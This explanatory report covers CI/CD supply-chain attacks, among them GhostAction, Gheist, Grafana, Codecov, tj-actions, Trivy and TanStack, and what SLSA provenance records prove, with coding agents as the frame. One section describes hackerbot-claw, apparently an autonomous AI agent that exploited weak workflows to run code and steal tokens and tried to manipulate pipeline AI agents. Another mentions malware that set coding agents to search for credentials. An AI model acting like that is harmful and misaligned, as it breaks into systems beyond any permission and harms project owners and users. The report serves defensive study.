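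In the October wave, the attackers sought 3,174 named secrets, about one for every ten repositories, compared with 2,577 in September, more than three for each repository. They seem to have stopped choosing their targets and tried nearly every repository the tokens could reach, most of which contained no named secret. GitHub blocked the malicious workflow from 9 October, so two later waves stole nothing. Some October victims had been hit before, so researchers suspect the attackers were counting on secrets nobody had replaced.

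After the block, the attackers targeted the developers. They sent a fake GitHub security alert that led to a copy of the login page, which captured the victim's password and two-factor login code. The page also silently approved an app that could change workflow files. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes another program that stayed on developers' machines after the malicious workflow was gone.

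Gheist is a separate campaign that used different workflow files and another way of extracting secrets. In *Gheist*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) found that the campaign had planted more than 13,500 branches from over 850 accounts since 15 September. The campaign's workflow wrote the repository's secrets to the job's log in a form that GitHub's automatic masking did not recognise, and the attacker then downloaded the log from GitHub. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses would not have helped, because the secrets left through GitHub's ordinary interface.

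The planted workflow gave its repository token no permissions, but the theft still worked because declared permissions limit only that token, not stored secrets. Agent workflows that declare permissions may therefore be less protected than they appear.

A new GitHub control stopped Gheist in public repositories. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs there until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting. The hold does not cover private repositories, where most companies probably keep their code, or the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, and the attack succeeded there. In some organisations, the attacker used the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from one of these organisations to list the contents of its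 AWS secrets store.

The hold also did not stop wfx-loot from running in many repositories a few weeks later, possibly because the attacker often hid the stealer in an existing workflow or a script the pipeline already ran, which may look less suspicious than a new workflow file.

*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes another October campaign, Testmetest, as separate from Gheist, though it also relied on stolen developer credentials. Victims overlap between campaigns, so adding up the totals would count some of them more than once. Fifty-seven accounts from Gheist's first phase had also been Megalodon victims. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker inserted the stealer into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind. Aikido judges that different people were probably behind GhostAction and wfx-loot.

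A coding agent that proposes changes usually needs a token that can push to a repository, the kind of credential attackers used in all of these campaigns. The agent still needs that token when it is kept out of production. Whether a thief could use it to reach production depends on which jobs a pushed branch can start and which credentials those jobs receive.

### What Grafana Labs lost

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had its pipeline compromised after attackers tampered with packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code first ran on the company's own runners at 19:21 UTC on 11 May and leaked credentials. The company replaced those it believed were affected but missed one.

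Exactly sixty hours later, an intruder used an automation account called grafana-delivery-bot to make a malicious commit, and began copying the company's repositories that afternoon. Grafana's security team learned of it on the morning of 16 May, nearly two days after the copying started, from an extortion demand the intruder had published. The company followed the FBI's guidance and refused to pay.

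The intruder copied all of Grafana's repositories. Most of Grafana's code is public, but the private repositories held internal tools, some features of its paid cloud service, and operational information. They also contained business contacts' names and email addresses, and addresses from old marketing campaigns.

Grafana found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems or to its cloud platform. It then gave access to its logs to Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, which reported "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in public or production repositories delivered to users. Grafana also says that the intruder did not alter its codebase, but its timeline includes staff finding and reversing code changes made by the compromised accounts. Both can be true if those changes were outside the code that users receive. The finding on customer systems is reassuring,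 though it depends on how complete the logs were.

The second attempt to replace credentials was much more thorough. Grafana suspended every application connected to its GitHub account within four hours of confirming the compromise, and within about thirty hours it had replaced or suspended every credential that the intruder might have reached. The company then froze all but critical code and deployment changes for more than a week. Staff audited 280 connected applications and scanned 1,200 repositories. Before a repository could leave the freeze, it had to pass a full review and start using a system that issues short-term credentials with narrow permissions.

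Grafana's case gives some support to the pipeline route. Code that nobody at Grafana had written ran on its build machines and led to the theft of all its repositories, but as far as either investigation could tell, the intruder did not reach customers' systems. The case also shows how hard it is to replace stored credentials under pressure. Grafana had its own security team and believed its list of credentials to replace was complete, but the list missed one, which was enough to allow the theft.

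### What short-lived tokens solve

A common response is that pipelines should stop storing secrets, and there are good arguments for this. A credential that expired with its job would have been useless to Grafana's intruder sixty hours later. GhostAction's attackers would have gained nothing by returning to old victims if the old secrets had expired. Owners would also have fewer credentials to find and replace after a break-in.

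In May 2026, after a worm had been spreading through stolen npm credentials, npm cancelled all tokens that could publish without a second login step. Socket, quoted by The Hacker News, called this breathing room because maintainers would create new tokens and the worm would steal those too. Trusted publishing prevents this because the pipeline no longer stores a publishing token for the worm to steal.

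An attacker whose code runs inside the job can use short-lived identity tokens immediately, so their expiry offers little protection. If the workflow can request these tokens, the attacker's code can too. Megalodon's code collected them, along with the job's means of requesting them. A lifetime of a few minutes is long enough for an automated attack, and the wfx-loot attacker typically ran the stealer and removed the traces within about one minute.

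An attacker can also use a few minutes of access to set up permanent access, if the deployment identity is allowed to create keys or edit access rules. The rules that wfx-loot added in Azure are the clearest example, because they work through short-lived tokens. Azure continues to accept new, valid tokens from the compromised repository, so the attacker doesn't need to steal any.

The rule that decides which jobs to trust is as important as the token's lifetime. McCarthy and Ramati found that in the private organisations Gheist attacked, the organisations' own workflows took on AWS roles while running on branches the attacker had planted. AWS was granting access to jobs on unreviewed branches. An organisation can prevent this by accepting a job's identity only when the job runs from the reviewed main branch.

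Trusted publishing has a similar limit. People may notice when an attacker publishes from another computer with a stolen password, because the release arrives by an unusual route, but malicious code released through the approved pipeline gives no such warning. Zorz reports that during wfx-loot, projects' automated publishing carried the malicious code into a PHP package and a Go module, though the copies in the Go module were in a workflow file that Go builds never run.

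Short-lived job tokens also do not protect the credentials with which most of these campaigns began. GhostAction, Megalodon, Gheist and wfx-loot relied largely on tokens that belonged to developers, bots and connected apps, which exist outside any pipeline job. A firm has to shorten the lifetimes and narrow the permissions of those tokens too, including the ones it gives to its coding agents. If it also restricts each deployment identity to reviewed code and prevents it from creating keys or changing access rules, a stolen developer token is no longer enough to reach production through that identity. The attacker then has to get code past the gates, or into something that the approved job already downloads and runs.

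## Build machines, shared caches and third-party steps

An approved job runs a lot of code that nobody in the organisation has reviewed. Besides the project's own code, the runner executes third-party steps, packages downloaded during the job, files saved from earlier runs, and sometimes scripts proposed by strangers. An attacker who alters any of these can change what the organisation releases without touching production or the reviewed source.

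### What a runner executes

The online shop's release job might start with one action that fetches the code and another that lists the files changed since the last release. Outside companies or volunteers often maintain such actions. The workflow file specifies each action's name and version, and the runner downloads the action's code at the start of the job. All the steps share a machine, so even an action meant only to list files may be able to read the job's credentials or alter the program before a later step packages it.

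Next, the job installs dependencies, the packages that the shop's code relies on. A project that lists twenty packages may install several hundred, because those packages have dependencies of their own. Some package managers let a package run a script during installation, so a malicious package can run code before the shop's program starts. Most projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package. It prevents a silent switch to a newer version, but not a deliberate update to a version that turns out to be malicious.

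Downloading hundreds of packages is slow, so many pipelines save files from one run in a build cache and reuse them in later runs. The job computes a key, often from the lockfile, and unpacks whatever the cache holds under that key. If someone has stored altered files there, the job may run them even though the source code and lockfile are unchanged.

Outsiders can also start jobs through a privileged trigger or, in some workflows, by posting a comment that contains a certain word. They choose the names of their branches and files, and a carelessly written script may treat those names as commands.

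GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each job and discards it afterwards. Companies that operate their own runners often reuse them across jobs, so a program that one job leaves behind can interfere with later builds.

### SolarWinds and Codecov

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service ran a program on the server that built Orion. During each build, the program replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. The repository never contained the altered file, so code review would not have caught it. SolarWinds signed the finished software and distributed it as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020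 while investigating a breach of its own systems.

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Many customers' pipelines downloaded a small script from Codecov on every run to upload their results. From 31 January 2021, an attacker who had obtained one of Codecov's credentials repeatedly altered the script so that it also copied out the settings of the customer's job, which often included secrets. This continued for two months, until a customer found that the script's fingerprint did not match the one Codecov had published. The exposed secrets included the key that the software company HashiCorp used to sign its releases. The attack did not require any malicious code in HashiCorp's repositories.

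### Movable version labels: tj-actions/changed-files

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change touches. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025, and most referred to it by a version label. On 14 March an attacker with a stolen bot token moved nearly all of those labels to one malicious commit. The next time a pipeline called the action, the runner downloaded the new code, which copied secrets from the runner's memory into the job's log, where anyone could read them if the repository was public.

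The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 public repositories that referred to the action, but only 614 ran it while the malicious code was in place. Of those, 218 printed secrets to their logs, or about 1% of the 23,000 repositories. Most of the leaked secrets were repository tokens that expired soon afterwards.

The number was low partly because of luck. StepSecurity noticed the attack within a day because the action began contacting an unexpected address, and the malicious code wrote the secrets to logs when it could have sent them to the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks later concluded that the attacker first targeted a project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and widened the attack when that failed. It traced the original token theft, about three months earlier, to a privileged trigger in another project, SpotBugs.

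Pinning an action to a fingerprint would have protected a repository, unless somebody updated the pin during the attack. But a pinned action may still call other actions by label or download the newest version of a program when it runs, and the workflow file shows neither.

### An agent that searched for weak workflows

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for badly protected workflows and attacked the ones it found. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and it asked for cryptocurrency donations. StepSecurity's investigation of the campaign, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), identified at least seven targets, including repositories of Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. On 1 March, Robinson (2026) issued a high-severity warning to open-source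 projects, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*.

The account's description of itself is the main public evidence that an AI model chose the attacks. The account's persistence fits that claim. At awesome-go, a list of Go software with more than 140,000 stars, it made six attempts in eighteen hours and revised its approach each time. The first four failed, but the last two got its code to run in a job with a privileged trigger, and it obtained a token that could change the repository and merge pull requests. The same weaknesses were open to a person, who might have managed this with a good script.

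None of those weaknesses was new. In the Akri project, any GitHub user could post a comment to start a job that ran a script from the user's own pull request. At Microsoft and Datadog, workflows passed a branch name or a file name to a script that treated part of it as a command. In two repositories, the account also tried and failed to manipulate AI agents that worked in the pipeline.

Sharma says in one place that the attacker's code ran in at least four repositories, and in another that it ran in at least six. Some of the evidence is indirect, which may explain the difference. At Microsoft, for instance, a step that should have taken milliseconds lasted more than two and a half minutes.

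Datadog's experience is better documented because its staff could read their own audit logs. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes the company's AI system, which screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious code. It flagged hackerbot-claw's first pull request 33 seconds after it appeared, but the pipeline had already tried to run the attacker's command after 17 seconds. That command failed. Eighteen minutes later the attacker submitted a corrected version, which worked, and two minutes after that pushed a new branch with a harmless commit to Datadog's repository.

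Settings that Datadog had applied to all its repositories kept the damage from going further. Nobody could push directly to the main branch, write access to version labels was restricted, and workflows could not create or approve pull requests. The job's token nominally had write permission, but these rules left little it could change. Hamsen and colleagues also confirmed that the job had no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix eleven hours after the first pull request. A scanner that reviews each pull request can help find an attack, but it cannot prevent one if the job starts before the scan finishes.

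### The first Trivy breach

Trivy is a widely used open-source program that scans software for known weaknesses, and many pipelines run it as a gate before release. From October 2025, its maker, Aqua Security, had a workflow with a privileged trigger that ran outsiders' code. In late February 2026, an attacker used this workflow to steal a token with broad permissions.

On 1 March, someone with the stolen token deleted Trivy's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, made the repository private under a new name and put an empty one in its place. Two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for code editors had already appeared. Robert reports in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* that the security company Socket found that the extension started up to five coding agents on the developer's computer and instructed them to search for credentials. Robert also found that nearly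 every way of installing Trivy depended on the deleted releases, so pipelines that downloaded Trivy from there lost their scan.

Hackerbot-claw's role in this is disputed. Sharma writes that the account stole the token through a pull request on 28 February and used it nineteen minutes later to post a boastful message in the repository. But Robert relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer drew from audit logs. According to that timeline, somebody was using a stolen token from midday on 27 February, about fifteen hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. A different account had triggered Trivy's pipeline early on the morning of 27 February.

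BoostSecurity reports that the maintainer thought the two accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a reference page kept by Rami McCarthy of Wiz, rejects this. It labels the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false, and quotes Aqua's later finding that the bot's behaviour differed from the other events. The logs do make it unlikely that the bot's pull request was the first theft. The bot probably found a hole that someone had already used, which raises concern about how long such holes go unnoticed.

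### The later hijack of Trivy's version labels

Aqua Security replaced credentials after disclosing the breach on 1 March, but it concedes in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it did not replace all of them, so the attacker kept some access. *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, adds that Aqua had not cancelled the old credentials all at once. The attacker could have used one that still worked to steal the replacements.

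On 19 March an attacker pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code, and did the same to all seven labels on a companion action that installs Trivy. The attacker also used aqua-bot, one of the project's service accounts, to start the release automation, which published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4.

Moving the labels changed old versions as well as new ones, so a team still using a version from 2022 received the malicious code the next time its pipeline ran. Many careful teams wait a few weeks before adopting an update, in the hope that somebody else will discover any problem first, but that would not have helped here. The attacker had copied the author, date and message of each original commit, so the history looked normal at a glance. The malware ran first and the real scan followed, so users saw the results they expected.

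The malicious release bypassed review in a different way. As ramimac points out, the commits behind version 0.69.4 never joined Trivy's main branch. The attacker created a version tag pointing to them, and the automation built the tagged code without a merge or a review. Trivy therefore needed protection for its tags as well as its main branch, and Datadog had both.

GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about three hours for the program and about twelve for the action. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious versions as container images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Microsoft (2026) reports that the same campaign spread to other developer tools, including the scanner KICS, the AI software LiteLLM and, in April, the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden.

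Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. The company builds them on separate systems outside GitHub, with separate secrets, and adopts new Trivy versions only after a delay and a security review. The open-source project lacked this separation. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, Trivy maintainer itaysk apologised to users and wrote that the team had "failed to adequately protect its supply chain".

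### How a stranger's files reached TanStack's release job

On 10 May 2026, someone copied the repository of TanStack Router, a tool for building websites, and gave the copy an unrelated name so that a search for copies would miss it. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the maintainer Tanner Linsley published the next day, describes what followed.

At about 10:49 UTC on 11 May, the attacker opened a pull request, claiming that it simplified the build. TanStack's main checks did not run, because they used the ordinary trigger and needed a maintainer to approve a newcomer's contribution, which nobody did. But that approval rule does not cover privileged triggers, and TanStack used one for a workflow that measured how a change would affect the size of the finished packages. To do this, the workflow fetched the attacker's code and built it.

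The code put altered files among the packages the job had downloaded. At 11:29 the job saved them in the build cache, under the key the release workflow would later look up. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request to match the main branch, closed it and deleted the attacking branch. The pull request had been open for 42 minutes, and anyone who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changed files.

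The developer of the size-measuring workflow had seen part of the danger. They had it build outsiders' code in a separate job from the one that posted comments, and noted in the file that the build was meant to be untrusted and read-only. But read-only permissions restrict the repository token, and the runner saves caches with a different, internal credential. TanStack's release job also shared a cache with jobs started by the privileged trigger. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports developers' comments that many organisations do not know workflows can share caches in this way.

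That evening, nearly eight hours after the attacker had left, a maintainer merged two unrelated pull requests. Each merge started the release workflow, which restored the altered files from the cache and ran them.

TanStack used trusted publishing, which let its release workflow request a short-lived identity token. The malware took one from the runner's memory while the job was running, then sent packages straight to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, npm accepted 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow. The packages had valid signed build records because TanStack's real pipeline had produced them.

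TanStack therefore already had several of the safeguards that security guides recommend:

- short-lived tokens in place of stored publishing credentials
- approval before a newcomer's code could run under the ordinary trigger
- a separate job for untrusted code
- tests before publication

The attack would have failed if the privileged trigger, the shared cache or the exposed identity token had been missing. TanStack acknowledges that it had never audited its privileged triggers, although the danger was well known. The method of taking tokens from memory had been public since the tj-actions attack, and the attacker reused the same script.

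The malicious versions stole credentials from computers that installed them and tried to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. npm received the first malicious version at 19:20:39, and about a minute later the malicious code was running on Grafana Labs' build machines. More than 170 packages became infected, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to SLSA, the project behind a standard for securing software builds.

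Outside researchers reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alarm on its own releases and could not withdraw the packages itself, because npm does not let a maintainer remove a version that other packages depend on. It could mark the versions as unsafe, but had to wait for npm's staff to remove them. TanStack has since deleted its caches, removed the privileged trigger and pinned its third-party actions. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack also considered restricting pull requests from outsiders.

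### Why the failed tests did not stop the release

Both of TanStack's release runs failed. The malware had broken the tests, so the workflow skipped its official publishing step, as designed. But npm still received packages during both runs, one eight seconds before the first run ended and one six seconds before the second ended.

A failed test can stop only the steps that wait for its result. The malware in TanStack's pipeline ran in the same job as the tests and already had a token that npm would accept, so it could publish without the publishing step. npm checked that the token came from the right workflow on the right branch, but not whether the tests had passed.

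A pipeline can remove that second route by testing and publishing in separate jobs. The first job builds and tests the package but has no permission to request an identity token. The second starts on a fresh machine after the tests pass, receives the finished package and publishes it. This would have prevented both TanStack releases, because the tests were broken and the publishing job would not have started.

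Separate jobs would not have been enough if the tests had passed, because the altered files could have put malware into the package during the build and the second job would then have published it. TanStack considers it lucky that the tests broke, and writes that a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer. A release job also needs to avoid any cache that less trusted jobs can write to, even if downloading every dependency again takes longer.

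SLSA suggests an alert when a package is published during a run that fails. This would have caught both TanStack releases within minutes, but by then Grafana's machines had already run the code. TanStack also complains that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases, and it considered going back to short-lived publishing tokens that a person approves. Someone would then have had to approve the malware before it reached npm, but every release would have been delayed.

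### If an agent had written the change

A rule that keeps agents out of production would not have stopped any of these attacks. In most of them, it would not have mattered whether a person or an agent wrote the project's own code. The SolarWinds attackers altered a file during the build, after any review. Codecov's customers ran a script that was not in their repositories. TanStack's two evening merges were harmless fixes, and the same fixes from an agent would have started the same release workflow with the same cache.

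Authorship matters more for the workflow files. The affected workflows called tj-actions or Trivy by a movable tag, or ran a stranger's code under a privileged trigger, because someone wrote them that way. People made both mistakes long before agents wrote workflows, so an agent that learned from public examples could repeat them. It could avoid the first if its instructions require pinning. A project can also use a scanner at merge to reject unpinned actions and unsafe triggers, whoever wrote them.

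Agents may also increase exposure by making more changes. Suppose a pipeline uses an action whose label stays hijacked for twelve hours, as Trivy's did. If the pipeline runs at random times, *r* times a day on average, the chance of at least one run during the attack is 1 − e^(−*r*/2). This is about 39% at one run a day, and about 92% if agents' pull requests raise the rate to five. Real runs cluster in working hours, so the figures will differ, but a busy repository is unlikely to miss such an attack by luck. Pinning the action removes this risk however often the pipeline runs.

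A project also cannot rely on the author's name to identify an agent's changes. The TanStack attacker attributed the malicious commit to an invented identity called "claude", unconnected to Anthropic's model, and the Trivy attacker used the names of real developers. Git lets authors enter any name, so a rule that sends agents' changes for extra review has to check the account that submitted them or a cryptographic signature.

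Hackerbot-claw is the one case in which an agent, by its own description, wrote the change. It had no access to production systems and no permissions in the repositories it attacked. It opened pull requests and posted comments, which is all the pipeline route allows an agent to do, and in several projects that was enough to run its code with the repository's permissions. Datadog limited the harm with rules that applied to every contributor and every job and would have worked equally well against a person.

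## What signed build records prove and what they do not

The malicious TanStack packages had valid signed build records, so checking the signatures would not have revealed a problem. A build record of this kind, called a provenance attestation, is a signed statement of which system built a piece of software, from which source and by which steps. People who install software cannot watch the build, but they can check the record instead. A company that sends its agents' changes through a pipeline can use the same records to make its servers refuse any file the pipeline did not build.

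### Inside a build record

Suppose the online shop has merged its agent's fix to the price rounding. The release workflow packs the new version into one file and produces a record of the build, which might contain these invented values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | storefront-5.2.0, digest 9f2c…41b7 | The file that the build produced |
| Builder | GitHub Actions, GitHub-hosted runner | The platform that ran the build |
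| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow, version 1 | How to interpret the parameters |
| External parameters | Repository shop/storefront, branch main, the release workflow | What somebody outside the platform could choose |
| Resolved dependencies | Source commit 7be0…d35a | The exact version of the code that the platform fetched |
| Run details | Run 4417, 14:02 to 14:09 | Where to find the logs |
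| Signature | Made with a key certified for this workflow | Protects all the fields above |

The digest is a string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different digest, so the record matches only this file. The signature covers the whole record, so changing the recorded branch or digest makes the signature invalid.

The SLSA standard, which defines most of these fields, treats the external parameters as untrusted. An attacker could have the same platform build a backdoored copy of the shop's repository, and the record would correctly list the copy as the source. The user therefore has to compare the parameters with the expected ones. By contrast, a user who accepts the builder has already decided to trust all the software, hardware and staff that could influence the build or the record.

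The list of dependencies in a build record is often incomplete. SLSA requires only best effort in listing them, even at its highest build level, so the record for a job that installs several hundred packages may list only the source commit. SLSA also treats the build cache as part of the builder, and a record does not normally list what a job restored from it. TanStack's attestations could therefore be valid without listing the altered files.

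### What in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA contribute

Three open projects supply different parts of the record, and in-toto supplies the outer structure. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) traces in-toto to 2019 research on checking that software went through the expected steps. An in-toto statement has a subject, a type, and contents whose layout depends on the type. The same structure can hold a build record, the results of a security scan or a code review, so one program can check the signatures on all of them.

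Sigstore provides the signature. Traditional signing requires a private key that somebody has to protect for years, like the HashiCorp key that the Codecov attack exposed. Sigstore uses short-lived keys tied to an existing identity. According to GitHub's *npm provenance public beta* (2023), the pipeline for an npm package sends its identity token to Sigstore's public servers, which return a signing certificate. The pipeline then sends the certificate to the registry with the package. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log that nobody can rewrite, so a project can check it for signatures it did not expect.

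Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets out what a build record should contain and grades how far users can rely on it. The grade depends on the platform that made the record, so two records that look almost identical can deserve very different amounts of trust.

npm's records predate SLSA's current format but contained much the same information. The example in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) gives a package's name and version, its digest, the builder and the source repository.

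### How a user checks a record

SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". At the online shop, the inspector could be a program that runs on the server before each installation. It would work through these steps:

1. Before the first release, the shop lists the builders it trusts, the key or identity that may sign for each, and the highest level it will credit them with. GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions, for example, but not for Google's build service.
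2. When a new file arrives, the program verifies the signature on its record against that list.
3. It computes the file's digest and compares it with the digest in the record.
4. It confirms that the record is a SLSA build record and looks up the level for this combination of signer and builder. An unlisted combination gets level 1.
5. It compares the repository, build type and other parameters with the values the shop expects, and rejects the file if any differ or if the record contains a parameter it does not recognise.
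6. If the shop wants more assurance, the program repeats the process for the dependencies, as far as they have records.

Comparing digests catches a file that somebody replaced after the build. A Codecov customer discovered the altered script through a similar comparison, and SLSA lists Codecov among the attacks that provenance would have exposed. Comparing repositories catches a correctly signed file from the wrong source.

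Step 5 is the hardest to set up, because somebody has to know the expected values. A user can accept the first version of a package and raise an alert when a later record differs, but this fails if the first version was already malicious. The package's producer can publish the expected values, as long as an attacker with one stolen account can't change them. Or the package's name can determine its source, as in Go, where the name is the repository's address.

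SLSA recommends that registries check records at upload, because one check then protects every user. But a registry cannot detect its own compromise, so users have reason to repeat the check when they download. Independent monitoring services can also verify packages and publish the results, but this helps only if someone acts on a failure.

### What the user has to trust at each level

The current standard has three build levels, described in SLSA's *Build* overview. Level 0 means that the software meets none of them.

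| Build level | What it requires | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the software was built, which may be unsigned | Everyone who could have written or changed the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | The platform, and everyone who can influence what runs in the project's builds |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from them | The platform and its administrators, and whoever controls the source and the build instructions |

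A level 1 record is trivial to forge. It is still useful against mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository, and it helps a company trace where its software came from.

Level 2 protects software after the build, because somebody who breaks into a download server can replace the file but can't produce a matching signed record. Protection during the build may be weak. SLSA's *Producing artifacts* requires some control to stop a project's own build steps from tampering with the record, but sets no minimum strength for it. The build steps are even allowed to supply the digest of the finished file. Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, and SLSA acknowledges that an attack on the record may be easy.

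At level 3, the platform must keep builds from interfering with one another, even within the same project. A build must not be able to reach the platform's signing key, change the environment of a later build, or put false entries into a cache that another build uses. An attacker would then have to exploit a flaw in the platform to forge a record, which most attackers could not do.

SLSA level 3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". The build can still download a program from the internet or hand work to a company's own runner outside the protected platform. The guarantee also doesn't cover a malicious administrator of the platform. SLSA argues, fairly, that higher levels would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, but those attackers controlled the build server. Users would have needed grounds to trust that server before relying on its records.

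### Whether the TanStack attack defeated level 3

Soon after the attack, several security companies reported that the malicious packages had valid attestations at level 3. StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the attacker had abused the legitimate release pipeline. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, called the attack the first documented case of npm malware shipped with valid level 3 provenance, citing the security companies StepSecurity, Wiz and Snyk. On this reading, level 3, the highest build level, had failed to stop the kind of tampering it was designed to prevent.

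The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was too low, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. The attacker had poisoned a shared cache, used it to influence a later build, and taken a signing identity from inside the job. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent all three. The project concluded that a level 3 platform would have blocked the cache poisoning, and therefore this route into the release job.

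Older documents support that answer, although SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard. Three years before the attack, SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) described npm's new records as level 2 and announced a separate builder for projects that wanted level 3. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* also rates GitHub's attestations for other kinds of software at level 2, unless the project takes further measures. SLSA did not downgrade npm after the attack, so the claim that the attack defeated level 3 is wrong.

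StepSecurity said that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. The reports were right about this practical lesson, and SLSA accepts it. A check for the expected builder would have passed the malicious packages, since their records gave the correct platform, repository, workflow and branch.

Those details were correct because they came from GitHub. The malware used the job's stolen identity token to obtain a certificate from Sigstore, so it did not need to invent a repository or a workflow. Less than ten months earlier, in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), GitHub had promised publishing credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The theft of the token undercut that promise. SLSA calls the resulting records accurate, and they did correctly identify the builder and the source. But a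 reader would naturally have assumed that the workflow's publishing step had released the packages, and that step never ran.

A project on GitHub can reach level 3 by moving its build into a reusable workflow that many repositories share. GitHub calls this the critical difference between levels 2 and 3, and points out that it lets an organisation enforce build security centrally. According to SLSA, this narrows the attack surface but shifts trust from each project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow.

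This can be a good trade for a company with coding agents, because an agent that edits the workflow file in its own repository can no longer change the shared build steps. However, anyone who can change the shared workflow, including an agent with access to its repository, can affect every project that uses it. The shared workflow could also have the same cache weakness as TanStack's release job. SLSA advises users to verify which level a builder really achieves.

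Even a flawless level 3 record would prove only which source and instructions a trusted platform used to build a file, not whether the project's owners intended the code that ran. If TanStack's attacker had hidden the malware in a package that the release job installed normally, an isolated platform would still have built the release as instructed and signed an accurate record. The same applies to the malicious Trivy 0.69.4, which the project's own release automation built from the attacker's commits.

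### Records of how the source changed

SLSA's Source Track addresses part of this gap by recording how each version of the code was created. Version 1.2 of the standard, released in November 2025, introduced the track (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA's *Source* requirements define the track's four levels. At level 1, the project keeps its code in a version control system. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, with a signed record of who made each change and when. At level 3, the hosting platform enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches and tags, such as requiring tests to pass before a merge. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

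The record also covers lapses in enforcement. If an administrator switches off a rule, the project must restart its claim to that rule from a later version. This makes it harder to disable a review requirement briefly, merge a change and turn the requirement back on without leaving evidence.

The Source Track would have helped against the Trivy attack because it requires organisations to stop anyone from moving or deleting tags the way Trivy's attacker did. The commits in version 0.69.4 never joined Trivy's main branch, so they had no source record for it. A user who required that record would also have rejected the version.

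SLSA's source records would not have helped at TanStack, where the malware arrived through the cache. SLSA also standardises only a summary of these records and leaves the format of the detailed ones to each hosting platform, so most users will rely on the platform's own judgement of which level a project meets.

At level 4, a "trusted person" must be a human, so an agent's approval does not count. If a trusted person uploads a change, one other trusted person has to review it. A change that an agent uploads needs two human reviewers.

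An organisation can waive this review requirement for a "trusted robot", meaning automation that it has authorised for defined purposes and whose identity and code no single party can change. SLSA's examples are fairly narrow tools, such as Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, but its text does not rule out giving a coding agent the same permanent exception. A stranger may be able to steer a coding agent through prompt injection without changing its identity or code. A company that grants the exception could therefore hold a level 4 record for changes nobody reviewed.

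### Summaries, rebuilding and hardware

A careful user might want to see a build record, a source record and a scan result for a package and for each of its dependencies, but few organisations can check all of that. SLSA addresses this with the verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier examines the evidence and signs a single result. A source summary might give the repository, the commit, the policy applied, a passing result and source level 3. This makes checking practical, but the user now depends on the verifier's competence and on its policy being strict enough.

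Independent rebuilding lets users check a build without trusting the platform that ran it. Somebody else builds the same source on separate machines and compares the results. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always give exactly the same file, any difference needs an explanation. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild would not have matched a package built from a poisoned cache. Some rebuilders publish their own copies, and a user who installs those avoids the original pipeline.

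Many builds are not reproducible. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists some ordinary causes: compilers insert the build time, parallel tasks finish in varying order, and tools record each file's full path. One non-reproducible component can prevent a rebuild of the whole product from matching the original. Nix, a build system that fixes the source, compiler and dependencies precisely, removes much of the variation between machines but can't guarantee identical output if the compiler behaves inconsistently.

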